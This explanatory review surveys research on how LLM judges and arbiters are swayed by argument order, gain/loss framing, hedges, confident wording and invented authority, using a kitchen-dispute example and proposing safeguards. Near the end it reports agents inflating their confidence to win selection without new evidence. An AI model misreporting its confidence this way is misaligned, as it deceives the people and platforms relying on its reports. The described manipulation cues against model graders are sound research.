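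Later tests outside the law suggest that the order of presentation still affects better models, but less. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) had models compare chatbot answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50 percent. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 for the small Qwen3 8B, but still more than 5 for GPT-5.4, a newer reasoning model. In *BayesJudge* (2026), where models compared summaries of texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent answers in 908 comparisons. It picked the later summary both times in 794 of them and the earlier summary both times in one. Haiku also favoured the second party in the legal trials, so this preference seems to carry over between tasks.

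The order of the evidence matters as well as the order of the speakers, and for evidence order there are human results to compare with. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) used six simplified Polish criminal cases from an earlier experiment with judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people. Each case had one passage pointing to guilt and one pointing to innocence. Readers rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 at the end, and some also gave an interim rating after the first passage. The table shows how much higher the average final rating was when the incriminating passage came last.

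| Who rated | Final rating only | With an interim rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 points | 1.77 points |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 points | 1.80 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 points | 0.60 points |

The order of the two sides affected GPT-5.2 less than it affected the human participants or GPT-4o. Asking for an interim rating increased the effect for all three, which is a reason not to ask an arbiter for a provisional view before it has read both sides. Bessis and colleagues also told the models to act as legal experts, to think meticulously or to be ready to justify their ratings, but these instructions helped little. The best one reduced GPT-4o's order effect by about a third of a point, and none eliminated it.

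Speaking last isn't always an advantage. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), which simulated jurors with language models, found that early impressions tended to stick and that a defendant's emotional statement could help or hurt. A party therefore can't rely on either position to help without knowing which model will decide. An operator can protect against order effects more easily, by running every case in both orders and sending it to a human if the verdicts differ. This would catch many unstable verdicts, but it wouldn't reduce a better advocate's advantage, because their argument is equally good in either position.

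### Better law or better prose?

An advocate can win by raising a legal point that the judge model would otherwise have missed, which is useful to the judge. It can also win by presenting the same points more attractively, which gives the judge no new information. Suttle and Lillis tried several ways to distinguish these two effects.

They reasoned that if GPT-4o lost because it missed good points, a summary of what the real lawyers had argued should help it catch up. Population persuadability did fall in 13 of the 20 configurations when the advocates had the summary, but it rose in six and stayed the same in one. None of the changes was statistically significant.

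In a sharper test, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argued against itself before four judges, with the summary given to only one side. The side with the summary won more often in all eight contests. Its win rate ranged from 51 to 68 percent, and only the highest, for GPT-4o before DeepSeek's chat model, was statistically significant by itself. Suttle and Lillis calculate that eight wins out of eight would happen by chance about once in 256 tries. The true probability is higher because the judges saw the same sets of arguments, so the contests were not independent. Still, GPT-4o gained more from the summary than GPT-5.1 did, which would make sense if the weaker advocate had been missing legal points.

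Persuadability was also lower for the Irish cases than for the American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. Language models have probably been trained on far more American law, so their arguments about it may differ more in substance. But there were only five cases from each country, so the difference could be due to the particular cases used.

Some judges responded to the number of arguments each side made. The side with more separate arguments won 59 percent of the time before the small Qwen3-8B with reasoning, but only 43 percent before one version of Gemini 3 Pro. Padding a submission might therefore help with some arbiters and hurt with others. Arguments built mainly on the wording of the law also won more often than those built on its purpose. This may reflect the cases more than the judges, since lawyers tend to appeal to a law's purpose when its wording doesn't help them.

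Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side of the same case, and the graduates chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. The judge models ranked GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did.

The two graduates disagreed with each other too often for the gap between them and the models to show that the models respond to something lawyers don't value. They agreed on which argument was better in only 100 of the 180 pairs, when coin tosses would have produced about 90 agreements. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.116.

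Legal content explains some of the better advocate's advantage, but the tests can't show how much. If the advantage comes from points the other side left out, an operator could have a model list the best arguments for both sides before deciding. If it comes from the prose, the operator might do better to reduce each submission to a plain list of claims.

### How persuadable should an arbiter be?

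A score of zero isn't the goal, because the legal maxim *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side") would be pointless if hearing the other side could never change the result. Suttle and Lillis argue that a judge must be open to argument while still making the decision. They decline to name a correct score, and write that whether their models are excessively persuadable is "ultimately a political question".

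Openness and undue influence are easier to separate when the right answer is known. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) measures undue influence as gullibility, the share of correct answers that a model abandons after misleading persuasion, and openness as receptiveness, the share of wrong answers that it corrects after sound persuasion. A good arbiter would have low gullibility and high receptiveness. Persuadability can't distinguish the two, because a judge that follows the better advocate scores the same whether it moves towards the right answer or away from it. Experiments such as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) avoid this problem by staging debates on questions with known answers.

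Good advocacy may improve decisions. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated Chinese civil trials and scored each judgment by how closely it matched the real court's. In 30 cases, a stronger plaintiff raised the average score from 5.47 to 5.82, while a stronger defendant lowered it to 4.91. Chen and colleagues think that a clear plaintiff helps the judge see what is being claimed and who is responsible. Another possible explanation is that the real courts mostly sided with the plaintiffs, in which case anything that helped plaintiffs would have raised the score. The judge model, Kimi K2.5, also scored its own judgments.

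The trade journal Legal Futures reported the Irish experiment under the headline *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, which claims more than the experiment can support. Suttle told the journal that people can't treat AI models as "objective analysts of law or facts". The trials support the part about law, but they didn't test fact-finding, because every judge was given the facts. They also used only hard cases, and advocacy probably matters less when the law clearly favours one side. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, accepts that other cases, areas of law or instructions might give different results.

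Whether a model is "too persuadable" also depends on how human judges compare, but nobody has given them the same trials. The evidence from real courts is only indirect. Nelson and Epstein (2022), in *Human Capital in Court*, studied 1,080 US Supreme Court cases involving the federal government's lawyers. Private lawyers who had argued there before were more likely than first-timers to beat the government's lawyers, even after adjusting for other differences. Earlier studies had mixed results. Nobody can rerun a real case with a different lawyer, as Suttle and Lillis could with their trials, so we can't say whether a 60 percent win rate for the stronger advocate is better or worse than what people already face in court.

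Suttle worries most about fairness, because a persuadable arbiter favours whoever can afford the best advocate, human or machine. In these trials, the advocates were all language models that anyone could pay to use, and the largest gap was usually between an older and a newer model from the same company. The owner might lose the kitchen dispute with the builder by using an outdated model to draft the claim. An arbitration service could reduce that risk by offering both parties the same drafting model, which would cost far less than giving them equally good lawyers. This would not help a party who distrusts the model or can't explain the dispute to it.

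## Does the same fact in different words change the verdict?

A better advocate can win by making a point the other side missed, or just by wording the case better. To separate these effects, researchers keep the facts the same and change only the wording.

In a classic demonstration from 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked volunteers to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. In the first group, 28 percent chose the gamble, compared with 78 percent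 in the second.

Similarly, suppose the kitchen in the dispute has twelve units. The builder writes "9 of 12 units fitted correctly" and the owner writes "3 of 12 defective". If every unit is either correctly fitted or defective, each statement implies the other, so this is equivalence framing. Without the total, "9 units fitted correctly" would leave open how many were not.

Emphasis framing, by contrast, changes which facts an account mentions or dwells on. The owner might spend two pages on the three defective units and one line on the request to move the sink. Leaving out the request would be selective disclosure. An arbiter may reasonably react to emphasis, since it can change what the arbiter knows. Dropping a hedge isn't equivalence framing either, because it changes how sure the writer claims to be.

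In ordinary conversation, the choice between two equivalent descriptions can carry information. A neighbour who says that three of twelve units are bad, rather than that nine are good, probably expected better work. But in a dispute before an arbiter, the owner will predictably count the defects and the builder will count the successes, so the choice carries no information and the arbiter should ignore it.

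### Gains and losses

Language models have shown the framing effect in the disease problem for years. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) found that GPT-3 rarely chose the gamble when the options described lives saved, and chose it more often when they described deaths.

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested later models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four risky choices. It presented each scenario in its original wording, two paraphrases and a mirrored version. When the models had no further information about the options, loss wording cut the share of safe choices by 27 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model.

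A group of 198 students also judged the same scenarios and could open cards with more information. When they opened one card or none, the gap was 19 points. The models therefore seem more sensitive than people, but the comparison is rough. The students always saw the gain scenarios first, so the order may explain part of their gap.

Risky choices matter most to a mediator, who may have to advise a party whether to accept a guaranteed sum or hold out for more. If the same pattern holds in mediation, an owner who describes a settlement of $1,800 as "losing $2,200 of my claim" could make the model more likely to recommend holding out.

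In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models high-stakes questions that stated the same probability as either a gain or a loss. The type of recommendation changed in 32.4 percent of the groups of matched questions, more than repeated runs of the same question would explain. Most of the changes involved uncertain answers rather than a switch from one firm recommendation to its opposite.

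Rewording a fact can also change a model's reported probabilities without changing its verdict. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a decision model called Jev that chose the certain option in all 1,000 runs of one task, under both wordings. But the loss wording lowered the probability it reported for the risky option by about 11 points on average. A shift of that size could change the verdict in a closer case.

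### Telling a frame from noise

A model may give different verdicts on identical text, so a single flip between two wordings is weak evidence that the wording caused it. Each wording needs to be run several times before the verdicts are compared.

Suppose the owner wins a share *p* of runs when the file contains "3 of 12 defective", and a share *q* when it contains "9 of 12 units fitted correctly". If an operator runs each version once, the verdicts differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two runs of the same version differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) or 2*q*(1 − *q*), and the average of those two is the noise. Subtracting the noise from the flip rate leaves

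flip rate − noise = (*p* − *q*)²

Counting flipped verdicts can make a real effect look small, because wording raises the flip rate above noise by only the square of the difference in win rates. If the wording moves the owner's chance of winning from 40 to 60 percent, the verdicts differ in 52 percent of pairs, but they would differ in 48 percent if the same wording were simply run twice. A reader who saw only that four-point gap might dismiss a 20-point advantage. It is better to run each version many times and compare how often the owner wins.

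Reducing the randomness of a model's output doesn't remove the effect. When Bessis and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.2 and reran their guilt ratings, the average ratings for each case and condition barely changed, with correlations of 0.996 for GPT-4o and 0.989 for GPT-5.2. At a low temperature, a biased verdict can look reliable because the model repeats it.

### The same quarrel, retold

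The largest test on disputes between people comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva's *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). They collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum on personal conflicts that Cheng and colleagues also used, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each post in eleven ways. Three rewrites made surface edits, such as changing the weather. Two retold the story from a different point of view or without the forum's usual language. The other six each added a short persuasive cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

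Four other models judged every version, choosing among five verdicts: the narrator was at fault, the other person was, both were, neither was, or there was too little information. This produced 129,156 judgments of rewritten posts. Each model also judged each original post three times, and the majority verdict served as the baseline. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and agreed that all preserved the central conflict.

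| Model | Three runs of the original not unanimous | Flips after surface edits | Flips after retelling | Flips after persuasive cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat verdict flips after surface edits as noise because the flip rate, 7.5 percent, is below the 8.3 percent rate at which three repeated runs disagreed, but the two rates are not directly comparable. Three runs have three chances to disagree, while a flip compares one new run with the earlier majority. If a case has two plausible verdicts, noise should produce flips only one-third to two-thirds as often as it produces disagreement among three runs. For GPT-4.1 that would be 1.3 to 2.6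 percent, well below the 7.3 percent observed. By this calculation, surface edits had a small real effect on every model except perhaps DeepSeek. The effect of retelling is far above the noise on either calculation.

The retelling figure averages two rewrites, which can make it hard to interpret. A third-person version, which called the narrator "the main person", flipped 27.3 percent of verdicts. A first-person version, which removed the forum's language and ended with "Am I at fault?", flipped 21.3 percent. The difference is only six percentage points, so most of the effect doesn't require a change of narrator. Some of the effect may come from the models' instructions instead of the retelling, because the paper mentions evaluation prompts "tailored to the presentation frame", which may have differed between the original and retold posts.

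A change of narrator isn't strictly equivalent either, because who makes a statement is itself evidence. "The owner asked to move the sink" is an admission if the owner writes it, an allegation if the builder does, and something like a finding if it comes from a neutral observer. A careful judge would weigh the three differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that retelling can change how readers see a person's intentions or role. The 24.3 percent therefore includes some flips that a good arbiter might defend, unlike a flip caused by writing "three bad units" instead of "nine good ones".

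Verdicts flipped most often in cases where the models were already inconsistent, and verdicts that spread the blame were the least stable. Fifty-eight percent of all flips changed whether the narrator was to blame at all.

### When self-defence backfires

The persuasive cues sometimes hurt the person they were meant to help. A sentence asserting the narrator's innocence increased the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. In one story, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea because it made her anxious. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question about whether he was at fault, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

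Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-justification as a sign of low credibility. The rewrites also sometimes removed expressions of remorse, which could explain part of the result. One deleted "I felt bad for blowing up" and added a claim that the response was justified. A human reader might also be less sympathetic after that change.

Reports of other people's criticism had the largest effect, adding 4.3 points to verdicts against the narrator. Of the cues meant to help the narrator, accusing the other person of past bad behavior worked best. For the kitchen owner, this suggests that writing "I did nothing wrong" would help little, while "this builder has done this to other customers" might work. But the second sentence adds an alleged fact, so the arbiter has to judge whether it is true rather than whether the wording is fair.

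### Questions that lean

A party controls its own account, but the operator usually writes the question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left 100 posts unaltered and changed only how they asked for the verdict. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 percent of verdicts. Moving the same instructions to the system message, where operators put standing instructions, changed 22.5 percent overall, but 39 percent for GPT-4.1 and 11 percent for Claude.

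With no instructions, 55 percent of verdicts changed, and the share blaming the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent. The models often gave supportive advice instead of a verdict, and another model had to classify that advice.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that how the question is asked affects the verdict more than how the story is told. Their samples don't quite support that ranking. They chose the 100 posts to represent four verdicts equally, but more than half of the verdicts in the full collection blamed the other person, and that verdict was the most stable. The smaller sample therefore has a larger share of cases that flip easily. Still, moving an instruction changed one in five verdicts, which is too many for an arbitration service to ignore.

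Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, tested a simpler change in the question. They gave 14 models 3,300 items to judge and asked about each one affirmatively and negatively, for example "Is this text toxic?" and "Is this text non-toxic?". The other tasks covered whether an answer was truthful, a sentence was grammatical, or a response gave usable help with something prohibited. Giving the same answer to both questions counted as a contradiction.

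GPT-5-mini gave contradictory answers least often, on 5.7 percent of items, followed by GPT-5 at 5.8 percent. GPT-4o and the largest Llama and Qwen models had rates between 7 and 8 percent. The smallest models did far worse. Llama 3.2 1B reached 66 percent, above the 50 percent expected from random answers, and Qwen 2.5 3B reached 60 percent, largely because it answered "no" to almost everything.

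Noise explains little of this, because when Hwang and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini the same question three times, its answers disagreed on only 0.8 percent of items. As with flip rates, the average error rate must be at least half the contradiction rate, which is about 2.8 percent here.

The written reasons didn't reveal that the verdict depended on the wording of the question. In one case, GPT-5 answered "yes" when asked whether a response gave concrete guidance for a prohibited video game, and pointed to specific design elements. It also answered "yes" when asked whether the same response avoided such guidance, saying the description was too general. A human arbitrator who saw only one of these explanations could easily find it convincing.

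Some apparent contradictions, however, are not errors. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, asked 23 models whether they agreed with a proposed action in 14 ethical dilemmas, using four wordings and 30 runs of each. On average, support for the action differed by 52 percentage points between the most and least favourable wording. But someone who thinks an action is allowed and not required can consistently disagree with both "they should do it" and "they should not do it". Two of the wordings also joined the action to a goal, as in "save the patient even if it means lying", which arguably makes it a different question. The 52 points are therefore an upper estimate of how much wording changes support when the meaning stays the same.

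### A question that names the answer

A submission can also contain a question, such as "Is this not a plain breach of contract?" In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested how much the answer named in a question affects a model's response. They used 594 short texts from law, finance and medicine, for which specialists had set the correct answers. In one, a customer asked whom to sue after a chain closed its local shop. The specialists classified this as a question about courts. The models classified it after reading questions that named either that category or a wrong one, such as consumer law.

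The nine models were all open and had 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. They answered 55 to 62 percent of neutral multiple-choice questions correctly. Accuracy rose to between 70 and 90 percent when the question named the right answer, and usually fell when it named a wrong one, to between 48 and 62 percent.

Kim and colleagues also tested emphasis framing by adding a selected fact from the text to a neutral question. This reduced accuracy less than naming a wrong answer in the question did. Llama 3.1 8B was right 77 percent of the time when the fact pointed to a wrong answer, but only 34 percent when the question named one. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 67 and 61 percent. An operator may gain more by removing leading questions from submissions than by checking for every selectively chosen fact.

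The benchmark's strictest score requires a model to answer every version of a question correctly. The models did this for 1.4 to 35.2 percent of texts on multiple-choice questions, and for none on yes/no questions. The zero partly reflects the number of yes/no questions, about 63 per text. Even a model that answered 95 percent of them correctly, with its errors spread at random, would get all of them right for only about 4 percent of texts. But these models averaged 52 to 61 percent on the yes/no questions, so they were also struggling with the task itself, including awkward negatives such as "This is not a courts question, correct?"

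### Are newer models steadier?

Larger models usually resist framing better than very small ones. In Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama answered every wrongly framed question correctly for 23 percent of texts, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so for 52 percent. The trend is less clear among the best models. GPT-5 contradicted itself slightly less than GPT-4o in Hwang and colleagues' test. But in Elkins and Chun's test, GPT-5.2's support for an action varied by 98 points across the four wordings on financial dilemmas, while Gemini 3 Flash's answers on legal and medical dilemmas didn't vary.

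Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably keep verdicts consistent either. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models, which changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts when the question format changed, close to the rate for the ordinary models.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of newer models, based on 1.35 million trials with ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Each model read moral dilemmas and was asked whether it approved of an action or, separately, whether it opposed it. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both questions so often that its measured bias reached 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. Reasoning reduced that bias by 0.70. Claude Opus 5 showed only small biases with maximum reasoning, but it had several without reasoning. Every configuration showed at least one bias, and neither size nor release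 date predicted which models were most consistent.

### Asking in both frames

An operator could guard against framing in the same way as order effects, by running each case twice. The model decides in one conversation whether the builder met the agreed standard, and in a fresh one whether the builder fell short of it. The operator also changes "9 of 12 units fitted correctly" to "3 of 12 defective" for the second run. If the verdicts conflict, a human decides.

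A conflict doesn't prove that the frame caused it. In the earlier example, two runs conflicted 52 percent of the time when their frames differed and 48 percent when they shared a frame. Most of the conflicts would therefore come from the case being close, which is still a good reason to send it to a human.

Huang found that GPT-5.6-Luna, without reasoning, seemed almost unbiased when asked whether it approved or opposed. When the answers were labelled A and B instead of "yes" and "no", the model favoured whichever answer affirmed the proposition, with a strength of 0.42. A tendency to avoid the word "yes" had probably offset this preference. An arbiter with the same preference would favour the party whose claim was posed as the question, and a simple yes/no comparison might not reveal it.

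Huang found that wording mattered most when a model was nearly undecided, and hardly at all when it strongly favored one answer. An operator who tests a service only on clear cases could therefore wrongly conclude that framing has no effect.

Another approach is to have the model consider the opposite frame before it gives its final answer. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tested this on eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions that might elicit social stereotypes. The model answers, rewrites the question in the opposite frame, drafts a guideline for treating both versions fairly, and revises its answer. On one benchmark, this reduced the gap in bias between positive and negative questions by 92 percent.

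The improvement was smaller on a benchmark of harmful requests, where the gap for Llama 3.1 8B fell by 46 percent. Much of that drop came from the guideline and the revision rather than from the opposite frame. The 92 percent figure also comes from questions where the right answer was always "unknown", because the text didn't contain enough information to choose a person. A method that only made models more cautious would do well on such questions but wouldn't settle the kitchen dispute. Lim and colleagues' examples also aren't always equivalent. For instance, "men are more rational than women" doesn't mean the same as "women are more emotional than men".

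Huang's remedy is to let the model state its decision in ordinary prose and have a second model record which side it chose. Two families of recording models agreed on 99.3 percent of decisions and never recorded opposite ones. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that removing the answer format changed most verdicts, but this need not conflict with Huang's result, because they also removed the instruction to judge, while Huang still asked for a decision. An arbitration service could therefore ask for a reasoned award first and extract the result afterwards.

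That removes the bias of the answer format, but not the effect of the parties' wording, because Huang never changed the stories. Wording effects are easier to guard against when the fact is a count or a probability. Zhang and colleagues found that rewriting probabilities in a standard form substantially reduced the effect of gain and loss wording. In the kitchen dispute, the operator could tell the arbiter that nine of the twelve units are fitted correctly and three are defective. "Shoddy" and "a few snags" can't be converted this way because they don't state the same fact.

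## Does sounding certain make an account more credible?

An operator can convert "3 of 12 defective" into a neutral count, but removing "I think" from "I think the damp comes from the builder's pipes" changes the claim. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), an early study of how such phrases affect language models, distinguishes hedges such as "about", which make a statement less exact, from "plausibility shields" such as "I think", which only lower the speaker's commitment to it. Deleting "I think" is a very easy way for a party to slant an account, because it doesn't change any fact that a plumber could check.

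### When certainty is evidence

An arbiter has some reason to treat confidence as evidence, because people who know something tend to sound surer than people who are guessing. Suppose parties sound confident 70 percent of the time when they are right about a disputed point and 30 percent of the time when they are wrong. A confident statement should then multiply the odds that it is true by 70/30, and a hedged statement should multiply them by 30/70. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability rises to 70 percent after a confident statement and falls to 30 percent after a hedged one.

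The effect is stronger when two parties contradict each other and exactly one is right. Suppose the owner sounds certain and the builder hedges. If they choose their words independently, this happens 49 percent of the time when the owner is right (0.7 × 0.7) and 9 percent of the time when the builder is right (0.3 × 0.3). The owner's claim is then about 84 percent likely to be true. If both sound certain, their certainty doesn't help the arbiter decide between them, because that combination is equally likely whoever is right.

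All of this assumes that the parties don't adapt. If certainty wins cases, parties who would have hedged do better by sounding certain. Once everyone sounds certain, the multiplier is 100/100, or 1, and confidence no longer helps the arbiter judge credibility.

Suppose half of the would-be hedgers switch to sounding certain, whether they are right or wrong. Parties who are right now sound certain 85 percent of the time and parties who are wrong 65 percent, so sounding certain multiplies the odds that a party is right by only 1.3. But a hedge still multiplies those odds by 15/35, or 3/7, the same as before. Hedging therefore hurts a party's credibility as much as it did before, even though certainty is now much weaker evidence of being right. This gives the remaining hedgers good reason to switch too.

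### Marking down "I'm not sure"

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested whether models mark down hedged answers even when the hedge is irrelevant. Their benchmark, EMBER, includes 2,000 answers that two chatbots, GPT-4 and Newbing, gave to factual questions. GPT-4o wrote two versions of each answer, one with a phrase of certainty, such as "I am confident that", and one with a hedge, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but". The phrases came from the 20 most common of each kind in language models' writing. People then checked the answers and edited them to sound natural.

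Five judge models, each given the reference answer, marked every version right or wrong. The table shows how many of GPT-4's 844 correct answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Plain answer | Phrase of certainty added | Hedge added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
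| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

With GPT-4o as the judge, hedging lowered the acceptance rate for GPT-4's correct answers by 19 points and for Newbing's by 6.6 points, so the size of the penalty depends heavily on the answers. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception among the judges, accepting slightly more of GPT-4's correct answers when they contained a hedge.

Hedging made almost no difference to human graders' accuracy. Nine people marked 100 of the questions, three for each version, and their accuracy was 87.3 percent for both plain and certain answers and 87.0 percent for hedged ones. A judge might defend the penalty by saying that someone who "cannot provide a definitive answer" hasn't really answered, but the human graders didn't treat hedged answers that way.

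Adding phrases that express certainty didn't help either. Most of the judges preferred plain statements, perhaps because some of the added phrases were clumsy, as in "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds". A party before one of these judges would do best to avoid both "I think" and "definitely".

Lee and colleagues also had the judges choose between a right and a wrong answer to the same instruction. Adding a hedge to the right answer lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 93.3 to 88.3 percent and Llama 3 70B's from 88.5 to 72.0 percent. The effect was larger in a second comparison, where one, both or neither of the answers might be right. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6 percent of the time when both were plain, but only 22.8 percent when GPT-4o's contained hedges. The kitchen dispute is closer to this second comparison, because neither account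 is clearly right.

### Newer judges

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on 2026 models in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, using 500 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether hair keeps growing after death. A language model rewrote the wrong answers to sound certain and the right answers to sound unsure. In a separate test, it added invented studies or institutions to the wrong answers. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer, with and without a warning about the kind of bias involved.

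| Judge | Wrong answer sounds certain | Same, with warning | Wrong answer cites authority | Same, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

Confident wording alone hardly fooled Claude, and it fooled the other two models on at most 8 percent of the questions. That is encouraging, but the test was probably easier than a real dispute, because the models could use what they knew about hair and fingernails, whereas an arbiter has no independent knowledge of whether the owner agreed to a laminate worktop. Some of the hedges may also have been weak. The sample answer that Yin and colleagues label as hedged, "Nothing in particular happens to you hair and fingernails after you die", contains no hedge.

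Hedges still affect smaller models. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open models false statements, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 forms. The models were less likely to accept a statement that used "might" or began "My brother believes". Commands ("Remember that..."), formal language and appeals to authority were among the most persuasive forms. Words like "definitely" were not among them, which fits the preference for plain statements in EMBER.

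### Borrowing someone else's certainty

The owner can also attribute the certainty to an expert by saying, "A surveyor confirmed that the pipes leak." *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that the same false claim changed models' answers far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it was the user's own belief. Giving the expert's claim more weight is reasonable if the surveyor exists, but an endorsement that the arbiter can't check is a harder problem.

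In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added unsupported endorsements to wrong solutions to maths problems, then had models score the solutions from 0 to 5. One type of endorsement claimed authority, as in "A mathematics expert validated this response thoroughly." Another appealed to the judge's consistency by claiming that the method matched reasoning the judge had supported in the past. The solutions were otherwise identical.

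Four judges each scored solutions from six sets of problems, which gives 24 comparisons for each cue. The authority cue raised the average score in 18 of them and the consistency cue in 22. Hwang and colleagues report average increases of 2.5 and 3.6 percent, but those averages include only the comparisons in which the score rose. Across all 24, the averages are about 1.5 and 3.2 percent, or roughly 0.05 and 0.1 points on the five-point scale.

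These effects were small and differed between models. The authority cue raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on every set of problems, by up to 6.2 percent, but lowered GPT-4o's on five of the six. The consistency cue still raised GPT-4o's scores on four of them. In a dispute, a party might write that the service has always decided such cases in that party's favour, and a model without access to those earlier cases couldn't check this.

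Telling the judge to ignore persuasion weakened the effect of the consistency cue but didn't remove the problem. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make the problem worse, because the persuasive language carried over into its reasoning. Yin and colleagues tested a more specific warning, that fake citations and academic jargon don't make an answer correct, and it helped all three models considerably.

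Even so, their results for authority look much worse than those for confident wording. Question difficulty can't explain much of the gap, because both tests used questions from the same set. Hedging may explain part of it, though, because the rewriting also made some right answers in the authority test sound casual or unsure, including one that ended "not totally sure though".

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) added invented books, web addresses or quotations to one of two answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded these citations, but five newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalized them. For the median 2026 judge, the citations lowered that answer's share of verdicts by 22 percentage points when it was the worse answer and by 36 points when it was the better one.

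The form of the citation may explain the disagreement. Yin and colleagues worked a plausible study into the sentence, while Lukassen and colleagues attached bracketed references to answers that often didn't need any. One reference credited Nelson Mandela with the observation that a young bird finally leaves its nest. A judge is right to distrust such citations, but if it also distrusts real ones, an owner who attaches a genuine letter from a plumber could lose credibility by doing so. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only a test with real citations could settle this.

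### Rewarding confidence inflates it

The odds calculation predicts that parties will exaggerate their confidence if doing so benefits them. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues observed language models doing this in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). For each of 200 search queries, six model agents proposed material to answer the query, and a platform selected the two with the highest stated confidence. The experiment used Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro models.

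Zhou and colleagues first recorded each agent's proposal, evidence and confidence. They then asked the same model to state its confidence again, either neutrally or after being told that selection depended on it. The neutral condition was necessary because asking again changed the stated confidence by an average of 0.185, up or down, on a scale from 0 to 1.

When selection depended on reported confidence, the agents reported confidence 0.218 higher than in the neutral condition (95% CI 0.196 to 0.249). Among the agents whose original confidence fell below the cutoff, 95.8 percent now reported a number above it, although their evidence had not changed. A platform that relied only on these numbers would have lost most of its ability to tell strong proposals from weak ones.

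In a third condition, agents also lost points for inaccurate confidence. The increase shrank to 0.070, but 51.6 percent of the agents below the cutoff still crossed it, because the scoring rule penalizes small exaggerations only lightly. If an agent exaggerates its confidence by *d*, its expected penalty is *d*² multiplied by a fixed weight. With a weight of 1, the expected penalty for exaggerating by 0.1 is only 0.01, while crossing the cutoff brings the whole benefit of selection. Agents near the cutoff can therefore gain by exaggerating slightly, so adding an accuracy score is not enough to deter them.

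These agents were competing to be selected, not arguing a dispute, and they gave numbers instead of choosing words. They also knew exactly how the platform would use their answers. A homeowner doesn't know how much sounding certain affects an arbiter's decision, but could find out by running two versions of a claim through a simulator like the American Arbitration Association's. A party with many cases, such as a large building firm, could learn this from the outcomes of its cases.

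### The confident witness who turns out to be wrong

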